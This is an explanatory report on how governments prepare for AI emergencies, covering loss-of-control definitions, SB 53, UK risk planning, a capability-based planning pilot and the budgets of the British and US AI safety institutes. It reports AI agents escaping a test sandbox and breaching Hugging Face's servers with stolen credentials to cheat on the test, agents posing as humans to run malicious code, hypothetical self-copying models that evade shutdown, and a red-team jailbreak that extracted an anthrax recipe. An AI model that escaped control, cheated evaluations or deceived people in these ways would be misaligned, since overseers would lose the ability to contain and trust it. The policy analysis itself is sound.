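# Government capacity for AI emergencies: safety institutes, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and crisis response

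## Mass-casualty harm and loss of control: what governments are preparing for

Government capacity for AI emergencies is the staff, money, access to companies, legal powers and rehearsed plans that let a state act when an AI system causes serious harm or is about to. Most of this capacity is recent. China added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan in February 2025, and California enacted a law on the most advanced models that September. In October 2026, three US federal agencies published joint advice on AI agents that break the limits their operators set. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

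Governments are preparing for two dangers. The first is mass-casualty harm, an event of any cause that kills or injures many people. In AI policy, the usual worry is an attack that a model helps somebody carry out, such as the release of a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, which the 2026 International AI Safety Report defines as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts this definition and bases its emergency planning scheme on the difference between cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible.

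### A size and a cause

Mass-casualty harm and loss of control are often mentioned together, although the first is defined by how many people are hurt and the second by what went wrong. A loss of control may therefore hurt many people or none, and mass-casualty harm can have other causes.

The American definition of a "control incident" mentions neither casualties nor money. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that October 2026 guidance from the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA defines it as an incident in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed. The agencies distinguish this, where the AI system is the source, from the older legal idea of a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system is the target.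 The International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control includes the cost of recovery, but it doesn't mention casualties either.

An event can involve both mass-casualty harm and loss of control, because the first term describes the size of the harm and the second its cause. The table below sorts events by cause and by whether society can recover. Society recovers if its institutions and most of its population survive, even if many people die.

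| | Society can recover | Society cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack with an AI model's help** | A small group makes a nerve agent with a model's advice and kills 200 people in a railway station | An engineered virus, built with a model's help, kills so many people that civilisation never comes back |
| **An AI system acts outside its operator's control** | OpenAI's agents break out of a test and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face (July 2026) | A system copies itself so widely that nobody can switch it off, and people permanently lose their say over what happens |

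Only the Hugging Face breach has happened; the other three examples are hypothetical. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing its models in an isolated environment, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. Without human direction, the agents found a way onto the internet, used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers, and searched for secret information that would let them cheat on the test. The breach fits the American definition of a control incident well, but it fits the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control poorly, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and the damage was of a kind a company can repair. The example in the lower left cell is therefore milder than full loss of control, and one of the harder questions for governments is how much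 it signals a risk of the kind of event in the cell to its right.

The table has no separate row or column for mass-casualty harm. An uncontrolled system could kill thousands of people and still leave a society able to rebuild.

The row an emergency falls into determines what planners have to stop. After a chemical attack, police look for the attackers, and the AI developer can close their accounts. When an AI system is out of control, there may be no one to arrest, and Gruetzemacher's targets are the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots the system runs on. He also divides the loss-of-control row in two. In an "adversarial" loss of control, an AI system deliberately undermines human control. An "accidental" one happens without this, for example when many agents interact too fast for people to supervise, or when a society relies on AI for so long that it can no longer agree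 to turn it off.

The rows can be hard to tell apart, though. Under the American guidance, an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers. If an outsider hijacked the agent by hiding commands in a web page it read, that is an attack, and the agencies treat the action as instructed. If the agent did it without such direction, that is a control incident. The hospital would see the same thing in the first hours of either case, which is a fair argument for having one office take both kinds of report.

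### Where extinction belongs

Writers on AI risk usually discuss human extinction under loss of control, partly because the term is defined as a situation in which control is impossible to regain. An adversarial system would also, in Gruetzemacher's account, adapt to whatever responders do. It might leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices or restart once emergency measures relax. Loss of control could also happen quickly. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company hands much of its AI research to an AI system, which then improves so fast that the process can no longer be controlled. Human attackers seem less frightening by comparison because most of them want something that depends on society surviving, such as a ransom or a political concession.

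The "impossible" cases need not all end in extinction. Gruetzemacher notes that they vary in severity and that some would leave humanity marginalised or living in a dystopia indefinitely. "Irreversible" is therefore the better word for the right-hand column.

An engineered pandemic arguably belongs in that column too. Once released, a virus copies itself, and nobody can direct it or switch it off, including the people who made it. In one respect it is a more plausible route to irreversible harm than advanced AI, because a virus needs only hosts. According to Gruetzemacher's own analysis, an advanced AI system would need all five kinds of infrastructure to operate at global scale, and for now people run most of that infrastructure. But although a virus mutates, it can't anticipate a quarantine and plan a way around it, and isolated populations might well outlast it.

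Whether a biological attack or loss of control is the greater danger depends on facts that are still in dispute: whether a pathogen can be both contagious and lethal enough to end a civilisation, how much an AI model adds to what a skilled attacker could already do, and whether a machine could keep itself running against organised human resistance. None of this justifies treating loss of control as the only extinction risk. A government that planned that way would leave the worst biological case to officials who think only in terms of ordinary outbreaks.

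### One law that holds both

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts both dangers into a single legal term, "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text as enacted. A catastrophic risk has three elements, and all of them must be present:

1. There is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the harm. The work can be development, storage, use or deployment. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.
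2. The harm is large and comes from a single incident: either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property losses exceed $1 billion.
3. In that incident the model does one of these things: it gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

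The statute excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm that a model causes together with other software when the model's own contribution was not material.

Like the table, the definition combines a size of harm with a set of causes. Help with weapons belongs in the row for human attacks, and evasion of control belongs in the row for uncontrolled systems. Unsupervised crime by an AI can fall in either row, because the statute covers it whether or not a person intended it. If the loss is large enough, theft by an AI agent qualifies whether a thief directed the agent or it acted without instruction. The legislature meant to cover both kinds of risk together, and its findings list "biological attacks, and loss of control" side by side, under malicious uses and malfunctions.

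The statute's definition does not cover some serious harms. If a gang closely directs a model throughout a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property, the attack fits none of the listed routes, because it involves none of the named weapons, no missing oversight and no evasion. Gradual loss of control, in which a society becomes dependent on AI step by step, is also excluded, because the harm must come from a single incident. The definition also sets no upper limit, so an accident that seriously injures 51 people and a pandemic that ends civilisation are the same class of risk, and a state agency cannot use it to rank them.

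Legislators elsewhere have chosen thresholds other than 50. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, set the threshold for a safety incident at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The final version adopted California's definition of a reportable incident.

Other governments also group mass-casualty harm with loss of control. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) define an AI catastrophe as loss on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse, meaning at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars. They name two possible causes, AI that helps malicious people with weapons and AI that evades its creators. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The European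 Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The cyberattack category includes attacks in which people closely supervise the AI.

### Four instruments and one claim

Governments are building four instruments against these dangers.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks. Examples include Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of NIST. The US center's name follows a recent executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, has federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

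NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body that a qualifying safety event has occurred. In California, developers of frontier models send these reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Whistleblower laws protect employees from retaliation when they tell the authorities about a danger inside their company. SB 53 also exempts their reports from California's public records law, so that officials can receive a warning without it becoming public.

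A crisis response plan sets out who detects an emergency, who takes command, and who can order a company to cut off a model's computing power. It includes drills, since a plan that nobody has practised tends to fail.

This section tests the claim that one set of institutions can prepare for both mass-casualty harm and loss of control. Wasil and colleagues assumed something similar in 2024. They worked through three emergencies (an AI system that escapes control, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor, and users who get round a public model's safeguards to build a biological weapon) and made a single list of ten recommendations for the US government. The list includes a hotline with trained staff, inspectors resident in AI companies, an emergency unit and regular drills, and almost all of it applies to more than one scenario. NIST's current plans are more divided. MeriTalk's *NIST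 Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes an update to the agency's core incident guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and a possible second part on both misuse and malfunction, and a separate document for highly capable agents that stray outside their task.

One serious doubt about the claim is that laws requiring reports only after harm will miss the early signs of lost control. An agent that escapes from a test without injuring anyone may be the best warning a government ever gets. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported the state's position that the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act in most cases require harm before the duty to report begins.

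That paper also makes the doubt a weaker argument for separate institutions, because its examples include a model that helps somebody with a weapon. The developer can see the conversation but not what the person does next, and by the time there are casualties to report, it is too late to intervene. Waiting for harm is therefore a bad rule for biological attacks too. The problem is the reporting threshold, and a better one might serve both aims.

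The other doubt is that governments may neglect likelier disasters. Extinction is so large a loss that even a small chance of it can dominate a calculation of risk, and a safety institute with a few dozen specialists could assign them to rogue AI while leaving no plan for a chemical attack or a crippled power grid. How much this should worry a government depends on how much the work overlaps. Gruetzemacher wants sturdier food supplies, pharmaceutical supply chains and spare power capacity so that leaders would be willing to shut down infrastructure in an AI emergency, and these would be just as useful in an ordinary pandemic. Methods for catching a model that deceives its developers are harder to reuse for other emergencies.

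Officials' attention can also shift away from loss of control. In the scenario that Wasil and colleagues imagined, national security officials know that an AI system might escape its developers' control, but they rank this risk below misuse and competition with China. Some employees at the AI company are worried enough to speak up but do not know whom to contact.

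## Deciding what a government must be able to do

Before a government hires model testers or writes reporting rules, it has to decide what it wants to be able to do in an emergency. Planners usually do this in one of two ways. One is to rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the highest-ranked. The other, called capability-based planning, is to imagine a wide range of emergencies, work out what a government would have to do in each, and build the abilities that help in many of them or that nothing else could replace. American defence and homeland security officials have used capability-based planning since the 2000s.

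Mengesha, Collins and colleagues criticize governments for mostly ranking AI risks. Their paper, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), reports a small trial of capability-based planning instead. They take many of their examples from Britain, whose AI policy they consider the most advanced of any government's.

### How Britain ranks its risks

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register. The July 2026 edition has 95 entries, and *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) explains the method. For each risk, the responsible department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Officials estimate the chance of this scenario happening within a fixed period and score it from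 1 (under 0.2%) to 5 (over 25%). They also score the harm from 1 to 5, across seven kinds of impact that include human welfare, essential services and the economy. The two scores determine where the risk sits on a grid.

This works fairly well for floods, because hydrologists have records of past ones, but there are almost no records of AI emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues add that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years.

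The two-year figure is partly out of date. In 2023 the Cabinet Office announced in *About the National Risk Register* that it had lengthened the period for non-malicious risks to five years. The period for malicious risks stayed at two, and both still apply. Britain therefore assesses the risk of a terrorist using a model to make a weapon over two years, and presumably the risk of a model escaping with nobody directing it over five. Five years is a long time in AI, so the horizon is not the strongest objection.

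The floor of once in 100,000 years creates a different problem, because it makes a risk's inclusion depend on a likelihood that nobody can estimate reliably. Some forecasts put extreme AI risks well above the floor, and officials who believed them would include those risks. But experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. A department that picked a low estimate of the risk's likelihood could drop it, while one that picked a high estimate might have to place it near pandemics. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, warned a House of Lords committee that Britain was probably badly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

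How the register classifies AI may matter more than either number. The register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. The government separately analyses chronic risks, which are slow pressures such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and it counts AI among them. AI still enters the register indirectly, because departments must show how chronic risks make acute ones worse, and the 2026 guide notes that AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. This arrangement is workable for AI-aided attacks, because chemical and biological attacks are already in the register and AI can raise their scores. A loss of control over AI is harder to fit in, since there is no obvious existing entry for it to make worse.

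The government does consider loss of control elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Jarvis (2026) pointed to a separate AI risk register at the technology department that includes loss-of-control scenarios. Eight days later, in an answer with the same title, Narayan (2026) responded to a question about how departments coordinate their preparations for such scenarios by saying that many experts take the possibility seriously and referring to research at the AI Security Institute.

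### The influenza plan

COVID-19 showed that a government can rank a risk correctly and still prepare for the wrong thing. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. A speaker in a House of Lords (2023) debate recalled a senior official telling the Lords committee that governments around the world regarded the British assessment as a gold standard. But the planners expected influenza, and they had advised that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. By the time of the debate, about 211,000 people had died.

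The planners' reasoning was plausible. According to the Cabinet Office, they assumed that a plan for influenza would overlap considerably with a plan for any other disease that spreads easily through the air, since such diseases move fast and are hard to counter. But the plan did not allow for people who spread the virus without symptoms. If infected people feel well, a response that waits for them to fall ill and stay at home starts too late.

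The fault arguably lay in planning around a single scenario rather than in ranking risks. The government has kept the method but tried to repair it. In 2023 it replaced the influenza scenario with a generic pandemic. The Cabinet Office reports in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) that planning now includes all five routes of transmission, and that a review of the whole assessment is considering several scenarios for each risk, with changes to follow from 2027.

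Still, ranking risks pushes planners towards a single scenario. To estimate the probability of a pandemic, officials have to say which pandemic they mean, and they then tend to prepare for that version. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as predicted. Epidemiologists at least knew which features of an influenza virus might vary, but nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that escape their operators.

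### Planning for abilities

Britain already does some capability-based planning. Besides ranking risks, the government prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties, contaminated sites and the loss of essential services. It periodically checks its readiness in a National Capabilities Assessment. The 2026 round covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged its findings.

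Planning by consequences suits mass-casualty harm, because a hospital needs the same beds and antidotes whether or not a poisoner had help from an AI model. It is much less useful when the cause of the emergency is still active, because treating the injured won't stop an AI system that continues to act. The assessment also tests each capability against the worst-case scenarios in the government's planning assumptions, so it cannot reveal gaps in readiness for an AI emergency that those assumptions leave out.

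The United States has had a related problem. In 2007, its Department of Homeland Security derived a Target Capabilities List from 15 national planning scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 involved terrorism, and that the list leaned towards terrorism as a result. The scenarios continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed. Any bias in planning scenarios carries over to the capabilities list based on them, and much of the August 2026 pilot is an attempt to make that bias visible.

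### How the pilot works

The team started from four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological harm and AI-enabled cyber harm. Concentration of power, where a few people use AI to dominate everyone else, fits neither of the two dangers that governments usually consider together.

Within each class, the team chose three yes-or-no questions, which it calls axes, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers. For biological harm, the axes are whether somebody intends the harm, whether the person is authorised to use the capability for this purpose, and whether access is concentrated or widespread. A terrorist cell that uses a public model would fit one combination, and an authorised laboratory that accidentally releases a virus designed with AI would fit another. For loss of control, the axes are concentration, whether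 the harm is tangible, and whether AI systems have already begun to improve themselves.

Four classes with eight combinations each would allow 32 scenarios. The library has 28, although one chart in the appendix shows 29. The team chose scenarios for variety, without considering how likely they were. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, it chose the most severe one.

It then listed 65 capabilities, each combining a function and a target. "Contain × deployment", for example, means that a government can cut off a model that people are already using. The paper uses "capability" for something a government must be able to do and "capacity" for what a particular government actually has. Its method maps only capabilities, so finding out whether Britain or Brazil has the staff and legal powers for any of them would take a separate audit.

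Raters judge every capability against every scenario on five criteria. Three are yes-or-no gates:

- **Applicable:** the scenario creates a need for the capability. If it doesn't, the rater leaves the rest blank.
- **Deployable:** a competent government could use the capability in time without having prepared for it specifically.
- **Necessary:** no realistic substitute exists, so the response fails without the capability or without other measures that depend on it.

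The other two are three-point scales. Effectiveness runs from negligible to major, where the capability alters the course of the crisis. Externalities are the harm that the government's own action does. They run from low, where the action takes only money and effort, to severe, where the harm lasts for years or falls on people whom the original risk barely threatened. The team chose coarse scales because, with so few raters, it preferred a reliable order to fine distinctions that might be noise.

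### One capability, step by step

The paper does not publish its individual ratings, so the details of this example are invented. The capability is "contain × compute", a government's ability to cut off the computers running a harmful AI system. The scenario builds on one in Mengesha and colleagues' introduction, in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. Suppose this happens on a Monday. On Thursday the developer finds traces in its logs and calls the government. By the following Thursday, copies are running on cloud providers' servers in several countries.

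Raters first choose the moment at which to judge the capability. This is the earliest point on the timeline when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. On Monday the need exists, but no official knows about it. On the first Thursday all of these conditions are met, provided the servers are somewhere the government has authority.

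The capability clearly applies. It gets the top score of 3 for effectiveness because on that Thursday every copy still runs with one provider, so a shutdown would end the crisis.

It is less clear whether government action is necessary. It is necessary if the provider refuses to close a customer's account without a legal order, since only the government can act then, but not if the provider would close the account at the developer's request. One assumption about how a company behaves can change the rating, so raters have to write down their assumptions as they go.

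Now suppose officials cannot tell which machines hold the copies and have to shut down the whole data centre, so other customers lose service for several days. This disruption goes beyond money and effort but is well short of lasting harm, so externalities score 2.

Raters judge deployability at a later point in the timeline, the last moment before delay would make the action weaker or more damaging. Here that is the Wednesday before the copies go abroad. A government with no contacts at the provider and no clear power to order a shutdown would struggle to manage one in six days, so the answer for deployability is no, and the capability has to be in place before an emergency.

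A decision rule then counts the scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions. The team tried five rules, each for a different attitude to risk. The right-hand column shows how the invented example fares if its scenario is a global but not existential catastrophe.

| Rule | Conditions a capability must meet | Does the example count? |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, at least partly effective, externalities below severe | Yes |
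| Decisive-only | Top score for effectiveness, externalities below severe | Yes |
| Do-no-harm | At least partly effective, lowest score for externalities | No |
| Load-bearing | Necessary and at least partly effective | Yes |
| Worst-case | Same as load-bearing, and the scenario is existential | No |

A high score on one criterion cannot make up for failure on another, as it could have if the team had added the scores together. A government that changes its mind about risk can also apply a new rule to the old ratings.

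### Coordination first

Coordination ranks first under most of the rules. The two leading capabilities are institutional mobilisation (getting the responsible bodies to act) and joint action with other countries. Mengesha and colleagues conclude from this that a government could start work on coordination before it has agreed how likely an AI disaster is or how much risk it is willing to accept.

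The results differ under the decisive-only rule. Institutional mobilisation is decisive in just 4% of scenarios, about one in the whole library, while "Contain × deployment" is decisive in 32%, the highest share of any capability. Coordination apparently helps in almost every scenario but is rarely decisive.

Another reason for caution is that raters are instructed to assume that whatever a capability hands over to is already in place. Institutional mobilisation hands over to nearly every other capability, so its scores describe a government that can assemble the right people and also has working tools to give them. A government that funded only coordination would benefit less than the ranking implies.

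### Where existing institutions can cope

The paper's second finding is that scenarios in all four classes require about the same number of capabilities but differ in how many a competent government could improvise. The share it could not improvise is 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological and 36% for cyber scenarios. Existing health agencies and cybersecurity centres can do part of the work when AI is involved, but no comparable body has years of practice in recapturing a runaway model.

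Gaps in capability also matter more in loss-of-control scenarios. For each scenario, the team counted the capabilities that are both useful and impossible to replace. Some loss-of-control scenarios need 12 of the 13 capabilities it rated, all at once, while biological scenarios need few. If that is right, spending on one part of a biological response brings some benefit straight away, but a government that builds only six of the twelve capabilities it needs against a runaway system may, in the team's view, effectively have nothing. Even with all twelve, the response would succeed only about 54% of the time if each capability worked 95% of the time, independently of the others.

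Twelve is the maximum, however, and the typical loss-of-control scenario may need fewer. The count varies as much within a class of scenario as between classes. It also depends on a broad definition of "necessary", which includes any capability that other indispensable measures rely on. If each step of a response depends on the one before, from detection through to shutdown, almost every step will count as necessary. Real emergencies may well work this way, but the definition makes high counts easy to reach.

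### What the worst cases add

The team also found that nine of the 13 capabilities it rated would already be used in global catastrophes. Only existential scenarios require the other four, which are all forms of containment: cutting off compute, models, deployment and infrastructure. The team sees these four as a short list of capabilities to acquire for a government that wants insurance against the worst outcomes.

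The list may be slightly oversimplified. Only seven scenarios in the library are existential, but "contain × deployment", the power to pull a model out of public use, is decisive in roughly nine of the 28. Some lesser emergencies must therefore need it too, perhaps among the cyber scenarios, whose severity the team had not yet rated. A government that treated this power only as protection against extinction might acquire it too late.

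The worst biological scenarios added no capabilities to the list. But 52 capabilities are still unrated, so a civilisation-ending pandemic may need special preparation that the pilot missed.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

In the pilot, the authors themselves rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The full matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 cells, so having several raters score each cell on five criteria would take many thousands of judgements. The team tried using language models as raters, but accepts that they would first have to be checked against human experts. It says it does not "(strongly) hold" the preliminary results. Ratings of how well an action would work are informed guesses when no state has ever tried it.

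Adding more raters would not remove a deeper objection. The method is supposed to free planners from predicting the future, but somebody still has to choose the scenarios. Since every scenario counts equally, a far-fetched one has as much influence as a likely one, and the mix of scenarios in the library affects the results as probabilities would in a ranking. The preference for severe scenarios skews the mix further. The authors admit that leaving out weights is itself a stance, but argue that their choices are at least in the open and that adding weights would bring back the forecasting problem. They also compared their library with five possible worlds for 2030 published by the British government. Every scenario could happen in at least two of them, though the library fits the world of rapid AI progress better than the slow one.

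The ratings rank capabilities but don't show how much to spend on each, or when. A finance minister choosing between flood barriers and AI containment still needs some idea of how likely each emergency is. So the capability method is best used alongside a risk register, and Mengesha and colleagues present it as a supplement.

### An earlier assessment, from 2024

Two years earlier, Wasil and colleagues studied the same question for the US government with a simpler method. For each of three scenarios, they asked how officials would find out about the threat, how the news would reach senior people, and what the government could then do. The United States already had a general preparedness system with 32 core capabilities, but its national preparedness report did not mention AI.

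The paper found gaps at every stage. Developers at the time had to report only the results of safety tests to the federal government, so a company that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal test had no duty to tell anyone. A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to pass it to. A senior official might not see why a model that is good at AI research is a matter of national security. Once somebody had stolen or published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, no government could retrieve them. For theft and for biological misuse of a public model, the paper therefore recommended putting most of the effort into prevention.

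The assessment examined the reporting rules of 2024, but its approach still makes a useful comparison. Mengesha and colleagues class it with work that studies one kind of threat in depth and ignores the rest, which is unfair, since its scenarios cover both loss of control and misuse. Its real weakness is that it relies on hand-picked scenarios and has no way to rank its ten recommendations. The recommendations are concrete, but a reader cannot tell whether a hotline matters more than resident inspectors. The pilot can put "institutional mobilisation" at the top of a list, but it is less concrete, so an official deciding whom to hire now will learn more from the older paper.

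Both papers conclude that it must be clear in advance who is in charge. Wasil and colleagues wanted clearer responsibilities for each agency. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two cheap steps, naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which working relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators already exist. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because the papers used very different methods, though both rest on the judgement of a few researchers.

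It can be hard to decide which department should lead the response to an AI emergency. In Britain, the department that handles a subject day to day also leads when something goes wrong. The Cabinet Office argues that this gives the lead the relevant expertise and relationships. But an attack that uses a model and a model that has escaped could fall to different departments, and the two can look alike at first. Mengesha and colleagues found no British body responsible for working out, across departments, what the government must be able to do in an AI emergency.

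## Staffing and funding a government AI safety institute

Whichever department leads in an AI emergency, its officials will depend on people who understand how the model works. Governments have started to bring such people together in AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States each founded one in November 2023. The British institute has since become much larger than the American one, although most of the companies whose models it tests are American.

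### What Britain and the United States spend

| | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | US center (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (August 2026) | NIST, the standards agency in the Department of Commerce |
| Yearly money | About £66 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 |
| Staff | Roughly 100 (May 2026) | Slightly over 20 (late 2025) |
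| Head | Interim director, appointed September 2025 | The head of NIST, as acting director |
| Legal power over developers | None | None |

The British budget figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion article, and the British headcount from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

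AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the British institute's budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times. Both are about right. They differ because Transformer includes a $10 million loan to CAISI from a federal technology fund. The loan is spread over two years and raises CAISI's 2026 budget to about $15 million, compared with £66 million (roughly $88 million) for the British institute.

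Low pay is another reason why CAISSI is small. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House committee in July 2026 that experts in testing models can easily earn more in industry. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty". The committee had already approved a bill to write CAISSI into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he withdrew an amendment for that sum because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need, while Transformer's sources attribute the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the bill at $20 million. Either way, legislators can't estimate such a budget well until their government decides what it must be able to do in an emergency.

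In the October 2026 Budget, the British government added £120 million for AISI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents. According to *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the industry association techUK, £100 million of the biosecurity money will pay for a new laboratory. The initiative will also get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, so it should be as useful in a natural outbreak as after an attack.

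Britain will therefore have one new body for biological threats and another for rogue agents, alongside an institute that works on both. The difference between £165 million and £40 million is weak evidence of the government's priorities, because a laboratory costs far more than a team of investigators. All three bodies will probably compete to hire some of the same people.

Other governments have placed this work in different kinds of institutions. The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission and, as a regulator, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Japan placed its institute in a government-affiliated technology agency, and Singapore placed its institute at a university. The New York Times also lists institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France and India.

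Several of these bodies formed an international network in November 2024, and AISI and CAISSI have their own agreement to share research and testing. This cooperation depends on the US government's goodwill, because the most advanced developers are American. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration temporarily kept testing bodies outside the United States from using the newest models, and that AISI had resumed its tests by 12 October 2026.

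### New names, and what they changed

Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institute's name in the first half of 2025. Britain did so first, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not cover bias or free speech. Those risks mostly involve misuse, but AISI also kept working on loss of control. In August 2026, The Indian Express reported that AISI had found two leading models taking deceptive actions that nobody had asked for. One agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval to run malicious code on a live website. Two months later, the AI minister gave AISI a role in working out how to contain such incidents, alongside the digital department and the National Cyber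 Security Centre.

In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes his instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". All three are mainly risks of misuse. The focus on "demonstrable" risks also disfavored work on loss of control, because the evidence for that danger in mid-2025 consisted largely of laboratory experiments and forecasts. Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* relays a Wired report that officials had told the staff earlier that year to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" in models, a goal unrelated to misuse or loss of control.

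The institute's daily work changed less than the rhetoric. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged its main role to be more or less the same: testing models, drafting voluntary standards and dealing with companies. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists the search for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour in AI systems among its tasks. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when triggered, and the methods for finding one overlap with those for catching a model that deceives its developers. The institute therefore kept some skills relevant to loss of control, now classed as security work.

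The center took its third name, CAISSI, in autumn 2026, when federal agencies also published their guidance on control incidents. American officials therefore returned to loss of control under a name that mentions neither safety nor security, and after one of the risks had become demonstrable at Hugging Face.

### CAISSI in autumn 2026

In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, four days after he took over. Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent director since.

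Its public work stopped soon after Burns left. In May, the Commerce Department took down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. This comes from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and republished by Hindustan Times. Members of Congress started asking about the missing reports in August, and AP found in October that the center was still not publishing. The center has continued to test models for the government.

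AP also reported that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The evidence for this is thinner because it comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center. Critics fear that such an arrangement could let political appointees soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others told AP that being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

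The optimists have a point, because CAISI has had little influence so far. Transformer describes how the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The center seems to have tested them days beforehand, but the outcome depended on a contest among senior officials and business leaders with access to the president. But a testing body is useful to those officials only if its staff can bring them bad news. Closeness to the White House gives staff more opportunities to do that, but also more reason to hesitate.

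### Who needs to be on the staff

Testing for misuse and testing for loss of control require different specialists. The New York Times describes four AISI experts trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. When it refused, they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, until it supplied a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Evaluation engineers, who build and run such tests, can do all of this, but they can't tell whether the recipe would work or whether it adds anything to what a trained microbiologist already knows.

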